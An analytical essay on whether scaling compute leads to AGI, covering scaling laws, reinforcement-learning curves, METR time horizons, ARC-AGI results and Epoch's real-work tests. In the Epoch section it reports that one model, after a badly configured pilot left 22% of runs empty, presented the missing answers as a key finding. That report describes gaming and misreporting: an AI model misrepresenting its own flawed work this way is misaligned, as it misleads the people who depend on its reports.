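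Gundlach and colleagues' results partly support him. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the efficiency gains they reconstruct up to 2023 come from two changes, the move to transformers and the new balance between parameters and data that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended. Both help more at large scale, so a developer with little compute would have gained much less from them.

But an idea can be discovered with little compute even if it takes a great deal to find out how good it is. Sutskever pointed out to Patel that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips from 2017, which he guessed would be about two of today's. Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after it had been shown to work at higher and higher levels of compute, and Sutskever agreed. If AGI needs another idea of that kind, larger runs of the current recipe may never produce it,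 although a company with large computers would quickly recognise it.

### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* that today's models are already good enough for the next big gain, and that the weak point is how software calls them.

Language models do well on tasks like those in their training and worse on longer or stranger ones. Zhang and colleagues argue that a long, strange task can often be split into short, familiar ones. Splitting is also a fairly familiar task, since a model can outline a plan without knowing the solution. A system could therefore solve a problem unlike anything in training while each call to the model handles only a familiar task. At present people design most of the splitting by hand, for narrow purposes, and Zhang and colleagues want models to learn to do it themselves.

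Most of the evidence comes from a scaffold built to handle very long texts, introduced in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025). It stores the user's text as a variable in a Python session and gives the model little more than the text's length and opening. The model writes code to look at parts of the text, split it up and call a language model on each piece, in a loop if necessary. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes this kind of recursion as a stack of frames. The model reads only the top frame, solves the subproblem there and returns just the answer.

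In one test, the answers depended on nearly every pair of entries in a list of about 32,000 tokens, which easily fits into GPT-5's context. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 alone, 58 with the scaffold, and 76 when Zhang and colleagues allowed three levels of calls, although the lower-level calls went to the smaller GPT-5-mini. The average cost rose from 16 cents to 33 and then 39. These large gains required no new training. But GPT-5 already scored 43.9 with the text stored in Python and no calls to other models, so much of the improvement came from ordinary code rather than from managing other models.

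A second result concerns training. A model with only four billion parameters, working in the scaffold, solved almost none of a set of tasks that involve finding eight passages in a million tokens. After reinforcement learning on much shorter texts, it solved all of them, according to the essay by Zhang and colleagues. (The essay gives the training texts as 32,000 tokens with one passage to find, the earlier paper as 64,000 with two.)

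Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, tried 500 reasoning problems made of many linked steps. These are the percentages that GPT-5.2 solved:

| Set-up | Overall | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| With the scaffold | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
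| With the scaffold and written tips | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

Without tips, the scaffold made GPT-5.2 much worse at maths and computer science. The model often tried to search through every possibility, which crashed the Python session, and it rarely checked the answers its calls returned. Zhang and Khattab had Claude Code read these attempts and write tips, then ran the same problems again. The final score is weaker evidence because the tips were based on the model's failures on those same problems. But similar tips generally made the model worse without the scaffold, so the scaffold did contribute something. The biggest gains were in chess and logic, where a conventional program can do much of the solving.

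Weaker models manage recursive calls poorly. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48 on another long-text test with one level of calls but only 26 with two, because it makes frequent syntax errors and the extra levels multiply them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce the work with two other open models, reports redundant calls and a steep rise in token use. If managing calls well takes a strong model, then building stronger models and improving how they manage calls are partly the same project. Zhang and colleagues more or less accept this when they suggest that training models for recursion could become "a new axis of scale". They dispute the middle claim, but their proposal fits within the broad one. Their tests, mostly of long texts and puzzles, leave open how far it would go towards AGI.

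### The claim still in dispute

If reasoning models count as a new idea, developers had abandoned the strict claim by 2024. Nobody has refuted it. Pachocki reports that better pretraining is still making models much smarter, even when they don't reason in writing, and perhaps a large enough pretrained network would reach AGI. But developers no longer rely on that, so evidence against the strict claim isn't evidence against their current approach. The middle claim also matters much less in practice now, because the systems developers sell as agents depend on scaffolds and tools.

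The open question is whether the broad claim is true, and answering it requires a limit on what counts as "modest". A reasonable limit is that the system must still be a transformer, pretrained to predict tokens and then trained with reinforcement learning, with weights that change only when the developer retrains it. Everything around that core can vary, so agent teams, code tools, recursion and nightly retraining all count as scaling. The broad claim is false if AGI needs a network that retains what it learns from a few examples during use, or one of the designs that LeCun and others want to replace language models with.

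Even if a new architecture reached AGI, that might not show whether scaling the old one would have worked. If Altman's bet succeeds and a developer gets there with a design that needs several hundred times less compute, the old design might still have reached AGI eventually, but nobody would then have a reason to pay for the extra compute.

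## Whether more computing power brings predictable gains

The case for scaling has three premises:

1. A model's prediction error falls predictably as developers use more compute.
2. Lower error brings wider ability.
3. The trend continues until AI systems reach AGI.

The first two premises are about what compute has achieved so far. The evidence for the first is very good over short ranges. The second seems true on the whole but is much harder to quantify. The third depends partly on whether models can apply skills learned in training to unfamiliar tasks, and partly on supplies of data, chips and power.

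### The Big Blob and the Bitter Lesson

Amodei held this view by 2017, when he wrote a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", he told Patel in an early 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He argued that clever techniques matter very little compared with seven things: the amount of compute, the amount of data, the quality and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and two items concerning normalisation and conditioning, which keep a very large calculation numerically stable.

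Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own knowledge of the subject into a program, which helped at first. Then a more general method, using search or learning, overtook it because it could use the extra compute that cheaper computers provided.

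Sutton's lesson is about which methods work best in the long run. It gives no rate of progress and no reason to prefer transformers. Sutton is sceptical of language models. As Patel paraphrases the objection, a system with the true core of human learning wouldn't need billions of dollars of data and custom-built practice environments to learn Excel.

Amodei's list is more specific but still broad. He counts both next-token prediction and reinforcement learning as objectives that scale, so the move from one to the other doesn't count against his hypothesis. This makes the hypothesis closer to the middle scaling claim than the strict one. The list's breadth also makes it hard to say what evidence would count against the hypothesis, since a developer whose progress stalls can always blame the data.

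### The first scaling laws

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a language model's loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, the amount of data and the amount of compute. In a power law, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction, so the results form a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude.

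OpenAI's GPT-3, announced in May 2020, was a large test of the idea because it was more than ten times the size of any earlier neural network. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay about the model, reports that many people expected diminishing or even negative returns from such a jump in size, but that the benefits continued.

But Kaplan and colleagues were wrong about how to divide compute between model size and training text. For a tenfold increase in compute, they advised making the model 5.5 times bigger and using 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that both should grow by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case.

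The difference comes mainly from the training schedule. During training, the program makes smaller and smaller adjustments to the weights, and a model does best if this schedule ends when the data does. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule for every run and estimated the results of short runs from the middle of long ones. A half-finished long run looks worse than a finished short one, so they underestimated what a model could learn from a modest amount of text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same explanation. To check the point, Hoffmann and colleagues trained two models with 10²¹ operations each, one with the 4.7 billion parameters that Kaplan's law recommends and one with 2.8 billion. The smaller model had the lower loss.

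### What ten times the compute buys

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their results in one formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite data, because the next word in a text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the third is the loss added by finite data. Their sum is the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove.

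The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the model penalty is about 0.08 and the data penalty about 0.16, for a reducible loss of about 0.25. If a developer had ten times the compute and split it evenly, parameters and tokens would each grow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The model penalty would shrink by a factor of 10^0.17 and the data penalty by 10^0.14, leaving a reducible loss of about 0.17.

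Ten times the compute cuts the reducible loss by 29% but the total loss by less than 4%. The lower total loss means that the typical probability the model gives to the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%. This average improvement is small, but it can hide large changes in what a model can do.

The constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original results from the coloured dots in a published chart and refitted the formula to them. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had inflated the data penalty by about 13%. The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

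| Constants | Reducible loss at Chinchilla's size | With 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 0.247 | 0.175 | About 100 times |
| Refitted in 2024 | 0.157 | 0.104 | About 50 times |

The correction favors scaling because it halves the computing power needed for a given improvement. It also makes the constants consistent with the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla, in line with their two other methods. The old constants implied that a developer should use about 70.

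### How far ahead the formula can predict

A formula that fits past runs may still predict much larger ones poorly. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested this by fitting the Chinchilla formula to only the original runs that used less compute, then predicting the results of those that used more. The largest run in the test used 50 times as much compute as the largest one in the fit. The formula had fit the full set of runs well, but its predictions for the larger runs were poor, and they got worse as the difference in compute grew. Hoffmann and colleagues, who ran the original experiments, had seen a hint of this problem in a slight bend in a line that should have been straight.

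This matters more for forecasts of AGI than for planning the next model. A developer can refit the curve after every run and extrapolate only a short way, while someone who extends it by a factor of 10,000 depends on the formula where it is least reliable.

The constants also apply only to a particular kind of text and a particular way of splitting it into tokens. The K2 Team's flagship model finished pretraining with a loss of 0.98, far below the supposedly irreducible 1.69. This doesn't contradict the scaling law, because the model's training data and tokens were different.

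The general pattern seems more reliable than the constants. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in text in several places at once instead of writing from left to right. As computing power increased, the best number of parameters and the best number of tokens for these models also grew at about the same rate, although the models needed 2.2 to 6.7 times as much data as Chinchilla's rule suggests.

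Developers now deliberately ignore the 20-to-1 rule. Following it gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run. The K2 flagship was trained on about 640 tokens for each parameter it uses to process a token, so its developers accepted a higher loss than they could have reached with the same compute in exchange for lower running costs.

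### Scaling reinforcement learning

Scaling is harder to describe for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, because reinforcement learning has many tasks and many ways to score them rather than a single loss. Amodei nevertheless told Patel that reinforcement learning follows "the same scaling" as pretraining. He said other companies have reported that scores on maths contests are log-linear in the length of training, so each tenfold increase in length adds the same number of points. Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks, he said, but he gave no figures.

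The best public evidence suggests that the line eventually bends. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to compare training methods. They found that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as compute increases. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, sets out the formula, which in simpler notation is

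score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (M/C)^k).

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and k sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20% and has a ceiling of 70%, with k = 1. It scores about 25% with a tenth of M, 45% with M, about 65% with ten times M, and about 69% with a hundred times M. The first two tenfold increases add about 20 points each, and the third adds only about four.

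Amodei could be right about what Anthropic has seen even if the gains eventually level off, because the middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line on a logarithmic scale. To tell an S-curve from a straight line, someone has to keep spending on computing power until the gains shrink.

The ceiling isn't fixed, though. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and a larger mixture-of-experts model for 50,000. The larger model overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, and its ceiling was higher. Longer answers and larger batches of attempts also raised the ceiling, but they slowed early progress. Early stretches of training, which used little compute, predicted the later results well, and the first premise depends on this kind of predictability. But the scores came mostly from problems similar to those in training.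 Scores on a maths contest the models had not trained on showed a similar trend, which is encouraging, but the contest was not very different from the training problems.

### The price of thinking longer

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, has argued in a series of essays that recent gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning require steep increases in compute. If each tenfold increase in compute adds ten points to a score, going from 50% to 80% takes a thousand times as much compute. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over millions of users, but somebody has to pay for inference on every task. A chart that plots scores against compute on a logarithmic axis can therefore show steady progress even as the system becomes too expensive to use.

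The argument is a good reason to check what each score cost, but it is weaker as a forecast because the curve for one model doesn't show what the next will need. For example, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on OSWorld 2.0 in about half the time. High costs also matter less for some definitions of AGI than others. A few million dollars was cheap for a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, but an AI that costs more than the clerk it replaces would not, in practice, do most economically valuable work.

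### From lower loss to wider ability

The second premise, that lower error brings wider ability, is based on the fact that knowing some chemistry helps a model predict text about it. As a model learns spelling and grammar, a growing share of the errors left to remove are in harder subjects such as chemistry.

Chinchilla offers fairly direct evidence that a model with lower loss also does better on other tasks. It used about as much compute as Gopher but had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a collection of texts that runs from code to court opinions. It also did better on a large range of other tasks, and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a test of exam questions in many subjects, over seven points more than Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues also used a better version of the training procedure, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean, but the two models were similar enough to suggest that whatever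 lowered the loss also made the model better at exams.

How broadly a model generalises also depends on its training data. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1, trained on a narrow collection of fiction, did not generalise well to other kinds of text, and that models began to generalise when OpenAI trained them on a broad sweep of the internet. He remembered giving one a list of house sizes and prices. It continued the pattern, performing a rough form of linear regression that nobody had trained it to do. Amodei expects reinforcement learning to generalise in the same way as developers move from maths contests to a wider range of tasks.

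Marcus objected in 2022 that the scaling laws measure the wrong thing. He repeats in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (2025) that predicting words in a sentence is not the same as the deep comprehension that real AI would need. That is true, and the formula alone can't resolve the objection, because nobody can tell from a loss of 1.86 whether a model can debug a program.

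Lower loss doesn't reliably make a model more useful, partly because the loss is an average over every token. If one token in a thousand is the decisive step in an argument, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.004. Yet the model now gives the right step a probability of 37% instead of less than 1%, which could make the difference between failing and often succeeding. A model could also lower its average loss by getting slightly better at predicting punctuation, and become no more useful. So the only way to find out what a model with lower loss can do better is to test it on tasks.

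### METR's time horizons

METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is measured by how long the task takes people, not how long the model can run by itself, so a task that takes people two hours counts as a two-hour task even if an agent finishes it in 15 minutes.

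METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR pays skilled people to do them and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It then gives an AI agent six tries at each task, looks for cheating, and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

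chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and k again sets the steepness. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If k is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks a quarter as long, so a four-hour horizon at 50% becomes one hour at 80%.

The fitted curve does not show how much results vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

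Horizons have grown very quickly. The best model managed about an hour in March 2025. *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (AXRP, 2026), a podcast interview with a METR researcher, puts Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 50 minutes. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) used new, harder tasks and found horizons of up to 27 hours in November 2026, doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour to 27 in 20 months would mean a doubling every 4.2 months, but the two figures come from different sets of tasks. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, wrote in the blog Planned Obsolescence in February 2026 that forecasts she had made only a month earlier already felt much too conservative.

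The speed of growth is more certain than the horizons. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Counting the people who failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time is more sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

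Equal multiples of task length also don't mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 228 tasks and 26 AIs to estimate how a task's difficulty for an AI rises with the time people need to complete it. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent growth in time horizons more impressive than the earlier growth.

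The bigger doubt is whether the tasks represent real jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the chart as if it showed that AI will soon replace a large share of office workers. METR itself warns against this. Its tasks are self-contained and have clear instructions, whereas real jobs require background knowledge and dealing with other people. Agents do worse on messier tasks, and worse still when a person judges the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

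Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the gap using data from inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the horizons implied by METR's trend were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figure for real work and 41 times as long as Google's. If real-work horizons also doubled every 3.6 months, a gap of that size would mean a delay of about a year and a half. But Naam finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October, so the gap was widening. Four months is a short period, and Naam's comparison uses horizons estimated from another index, not measured ones. If the pattern lasts, METR's chart will become a steadily worse guide to AGI in the economic sense.

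### The Epoch Capabilities Index

That other index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combination of benchmarks. Combining benchmarks helps because any one of them is too hard for most models at first and too easy a year or two later. Epoch estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together, so it can compare two models even if they took different tests. The index's points have no natural unit, so they are useful mainly for comparing one gain with another.

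Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 in November 2026. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The previous record was 169, set by GPT-6 Astra on its release about two months earlier. At the usual rate, the best score would have risen by two or three points in that time, but it rose by five. GPT-6.2 Astra then roughly tied with Fable 5.2. These two models show that progress hadn't slowed down, but they are weak evidence that it had sped up.

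An index made of benchmarks also inherits their weaknesses, and even the models at the top of it fell short on Epoch's own work.

### How much of this is due to compute

Both charts plot ability against the date, not against compute. Over the same period, developers also improved their algorithms, data and scaffolds, so the rise in time horizons can't be credited to compute alone.

Recent events at Anthropic show how far capability gains can diverge from growth in computing power. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that, by METR's main estimate, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on Epoch's index as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty is wide, from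 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR guessed AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that compute had not started growing any faster. So if METR is right, the extra progress came mostly from more and better research, including research by AI systems. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

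This doesn't mean compute was unimportant. Automated AI researchers also need chips to run, and Pachocki calls automated AI research "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". Davidson also suggests that much progress may depend on algorithms that only help at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues found for the transformer. If so, it makes little sense to divide the credit between compute and algorithms, because the benefit of each depends on the other.

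The controlled experiments by Hoffmann and colleagues and by Khatri and colleagues do isolate compute, because they kept the method fixed and changed the amount of training. But they measured loss and scores on fairly narrow tasks. The direct test would be to train a model with 2022 methods and 2026 compute, then measure its time horizon. This would be very expensive, and the resulting model would be obsolete.

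### The "wall" of late 2024

In late 2024, several prominent people in the industry suggested that the gains from scaling were running out. Marc Andreessen, a technology investor, said in November that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said soon afterwards that some scepticism was healthy, because scaling laws are observations and not laws of physics.

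Marcus, who had written the article "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in 2022, felt vindicated. In February 2025 he declared that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. Some of his evidence was irrelevant, such as the commercial failure of a wearable AI gadget. His best example was Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI. It had 15 times the compute of Grok 2 but still made mistakes in basic maths and spelling.

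The Chinchilla formula would not have predicted a better result than Grok 3's. Starting from a model of Chinchilla's size, 15 times the compute removes only a little over a third of the reducible loss, so the resulting model should be noticeably better but still make plenty of errors. Grok 3 undermined promises that the next big model would be smarter than any human, but it was not a sign that models had stopped following the scaling curve.

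Marcus also doubted that inference compute would rescue the industry. Companies were showing off results in maths and coding, where they could generate huge amounts of verified training data, but he thought the method was unlikely to work on open-ended, real-world problems.

At first, the results fell between the two sides' expectations. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that a large increase in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour time horizon by the summer of 2025, but it didn't. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published that August, Greenblatt (2025) estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days, compared with about 210 historically. Progress was about 50% faster than before, but there was no very large jump, even though several companies had by then trained models much bigger than GPT-4.

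The time horizon METR measured grew from about an hour in the month after Marcus's article to as much as 27 hours by November 2026. Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that pretraining was "continuing to give us gains", and Pachocki reported much the same in September.

Marcus was right that developers could not reach AGI by pretraining alone, or at least that they had stopped trying to, but he was wrong to expect only mild improvements from the methods they used instead. His worry about checkable tasks has held up better. Pachocki admits that current methods generally improve "easy-to-measure capabilities faster than those hard to objectively quantify", and nearly all the curves that make scaling look predictable measure capabilities that are easy to measure.

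## Whether trained skills carry over to new tasks and learning on the job

AI systems have improved quickly at tasks that developers can measure and train for. For scaling to reach AGI, those gains have to carry over to work that nobody trained the system to do, and to skills that people usually learn only on the job. This involves three abilities that are easy to confuse.

Generalisation means doing well on tasks unlike those in training. If a model practises on maths contests and gets better at planning chemistry experiments, it has generalised. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours. Continual learning is lasting improvement from experience after a system has started work. A new bookkeeper who is asked by a client in March to group invoices by project should still be doing it in June.

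A system can have one of these abilities without the others. GPT-6 Astra works out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person, but its weights don't change while it plays, so without notes it would have to work out the same game again the next day. A model that its developer retrained every night on thousands of corrections would keep its improvements, but it would need far more practice than a person.

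### Sutskever's case for a missing principle

In November 2025 Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and called this the most fundamental problem. He was trying to explain why models have had much less effect on the economy than their high scores on hard tests suggest. One of his examples is a coding assistant that fixes a bug but introduces a second one. When the user points out the second bug, the assistant apologises and brings back the first.

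Sutskever partly blames how developers choose tasks for reinforcement learning. Pretraining used all the available text, but with reinforcement learning somebody has to choose what the model practises. He suspects that teams, without quite meaning to, take inspiration from the tests they want to do well on at release. That would be fairly harmless if models generalised well, because practice for one test would help with similar tasks. He compared a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best with another who practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, "but even more".

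Sutskever argues that something is missing because people learn many skills faster and more reliably than models do. Evolution may explain this for old skills such as seeing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours partly because human vision is so good, and Sutskever thinks that he himself could recognise cars well enough to drive when he was five. But people also learn maths and programming well, and those are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He concludes that people probably just have a better way of learning, based on some principle that AI researchers haven't yet used. He has ideas about what it is but wouldn't discuss them in public. He did suggest that people's sense of how well they are doing plays a part, since a learner driver notices a bad turn immediately, without waiting for a score.

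The step about maths and programming is the weakest. Maths is recent, but it may rely on much older abilities, such as language, planning and imagining shapes. People also designed its notation and textbooks to suit human learners. So people's success at maths doesn't clearly show that they have a general learning principle, although it makes it less likely that evolution supplied all the relevant knowledge.

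Sutskever raised another possibility, that neurons do more computation than researchers think. He described this as a potential obstacle, but it would partly support the case for scaling. If brains learn from few examples by using a lot of computation on each one, machines might be able to do the same. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models needed less text to reach a given loss, though they still needed far more than a person does.

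Sutskever dates the last "age of research" to roughly 2012 to 2020, and says companies then spent about five years scaling up a known recipe. He thinks a new age of research has begun because he expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference but not transform everything.

### Amodei's reply

Amodei accepts that models need far more data than people do to learn. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 20 years would take in about 220 million words, while the K2 Team's flagship model trained on roughly 50,000 times as many. In a February 2026 interview with Patel, *We are near the end of the exponential*, Amodei called this gap a genuine puzzle but guessed that it doesn't matter.

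His reason is that pretraining is not comparable to a childhood, because a baby's brain already has a structure that evolution gave it, while a model starts with random weights. Pretraining therefore has to provide some of what evolution gives people, as well as some of what they learn in a lifetime. Amodei places in-context learning, where a model picks something up from the text it is given, between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this view, the fair time to compare people and models is after pretraining, when models can learn a lot from a few examples. His example is a codebase that a new engineer might need six months to understand but a model can simply read.

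The comparison with evolution has a problem, though, because the human genome is too small to hold anything like the knowledge in a pretrained model. Its roughly three billion letters fit into less than a gigabyte, while the flagship's 379 billion parameters take up about a thousand times as much space at two bytes each. Evolution must therefore have passed on mostly a good way of learning, which is close to what Sutskever thinks is missing.

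Amodei also expects broad reinforcement learning to generalise as broad pretraining did. Patel asked why companies build practice environments to teach models to use Slack or a particular programming interface if models can learn on the fly. Amodei answered that the aim is to give the model enough variety that it generalises to other skills, not to cover every skill.

This is plausible, but outsiders can hardly check it because the companies don't publish their lists of training tasks. A model that generalises well and a model that has practised nearly everything would get similar scores. The difference might not matter much for OpenAI's definition of AGI if the practice covered enough of the economy, but it would matter a great deal for Chollet's.

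### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure generalisation directly. In the first two versions, each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. A hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to find the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize reports its top scores only on tasks it hasn't published, to stop models from memorising the answers. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten members of the public tried each ARC-AGI-2 task, and at least two solved it without any training.

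AI models did very badly on ARC-AGI-2 at first. OpenAI's o3 scored 3% in May 2025 (Chollet and colleagues, *ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). By December 2025, the best commercial model that ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6% at $2.20 per task. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

Progress was even faster on ARC-AGI-3, which uses games without instructions. When ARC Prize launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and frontier models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard set-up and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

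The two set-ups differ in how much the model can remember. In the standard one, ARC Prize explains, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises older parts of the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored only 7.8% in the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI objected in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that commercial developers adapt the software to each model. ARC Prize replied that a standard set-up makes comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

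GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that memory made most of the difference. With the standard set-up, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning ARC Prize allowed. With the adapted set-up, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning turned off. Much of its difficulty with the standard set-up therefore came from having to keep track of the games through notes alone, rather than from an inability to work them out.

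These results are strong evidence against the idea that language models can only repeat patterns from their training data. Astra needed about half as many moves as people on average, whereas ARC Prize had expected AI to need many more even when it won. Astra created a shorthand for the rules and objects in each game, and when researchers let it run code, it wrote small programs to plan its moves. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs explicit symbols, felt vindicated by the shorthand, but said the key question was how robust this ability is.

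One reason for doubt is that success at one ARC test has not reliably meant success at the next, as these scores from 2026 show:

| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (September) | 83.9% | 72.4% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 95.8% | 100% |

Sonnet and Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines, score almost the same at finding the rule behind a set of grids, but about 70 points apart at working out a game. ARC Prize doesn't list the set-ups separately, so differences between them may explain some of the gap. Still, if the grids measured a general ability to handle unfamiliar tasks, the game scores should be closer.

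Developers can also make unlimited practice puzzles once they know a test's format. Models did terribly on ARC-AGI-2 and then again on ARC-AGI-3, which people who agree with Sutskever could cite as a sign that models have to learn each format separately. Those who agree with Amodei could reply that the second recovery took about six months, much less than the first. An existing model's score on the day a fourth version appears would be better evidence than either, because developers would not have had time to train the model on the new format.

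### Real work that is hard to grade

Epoch AI has tested models on less tidy tasks, taken from its own employees' work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Researchers graded the results by the standards they would use for a colleague. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would hand a task over only to a model that met all of its requirements.

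Some of the failures were due to poor judgement more than a lack of skill. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable had plenty of examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

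In November GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. Still, no model met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Hong found that the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important results. They also preferred their own work to better work by people. Astra and Fable score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmarks, so the index can miss a 17-point difference on real work.

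A model can get 100% on ARC-AGI-3 and still fail every task at a small research group, partly because completing a task means meeting all of its requirements. If a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 95% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others, it will meet all of them only 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of the time. At 82% per requirement, the figure is about 2%. A model can therefore get much better at the parts of a job long before anyone can trust it to do the whole job.

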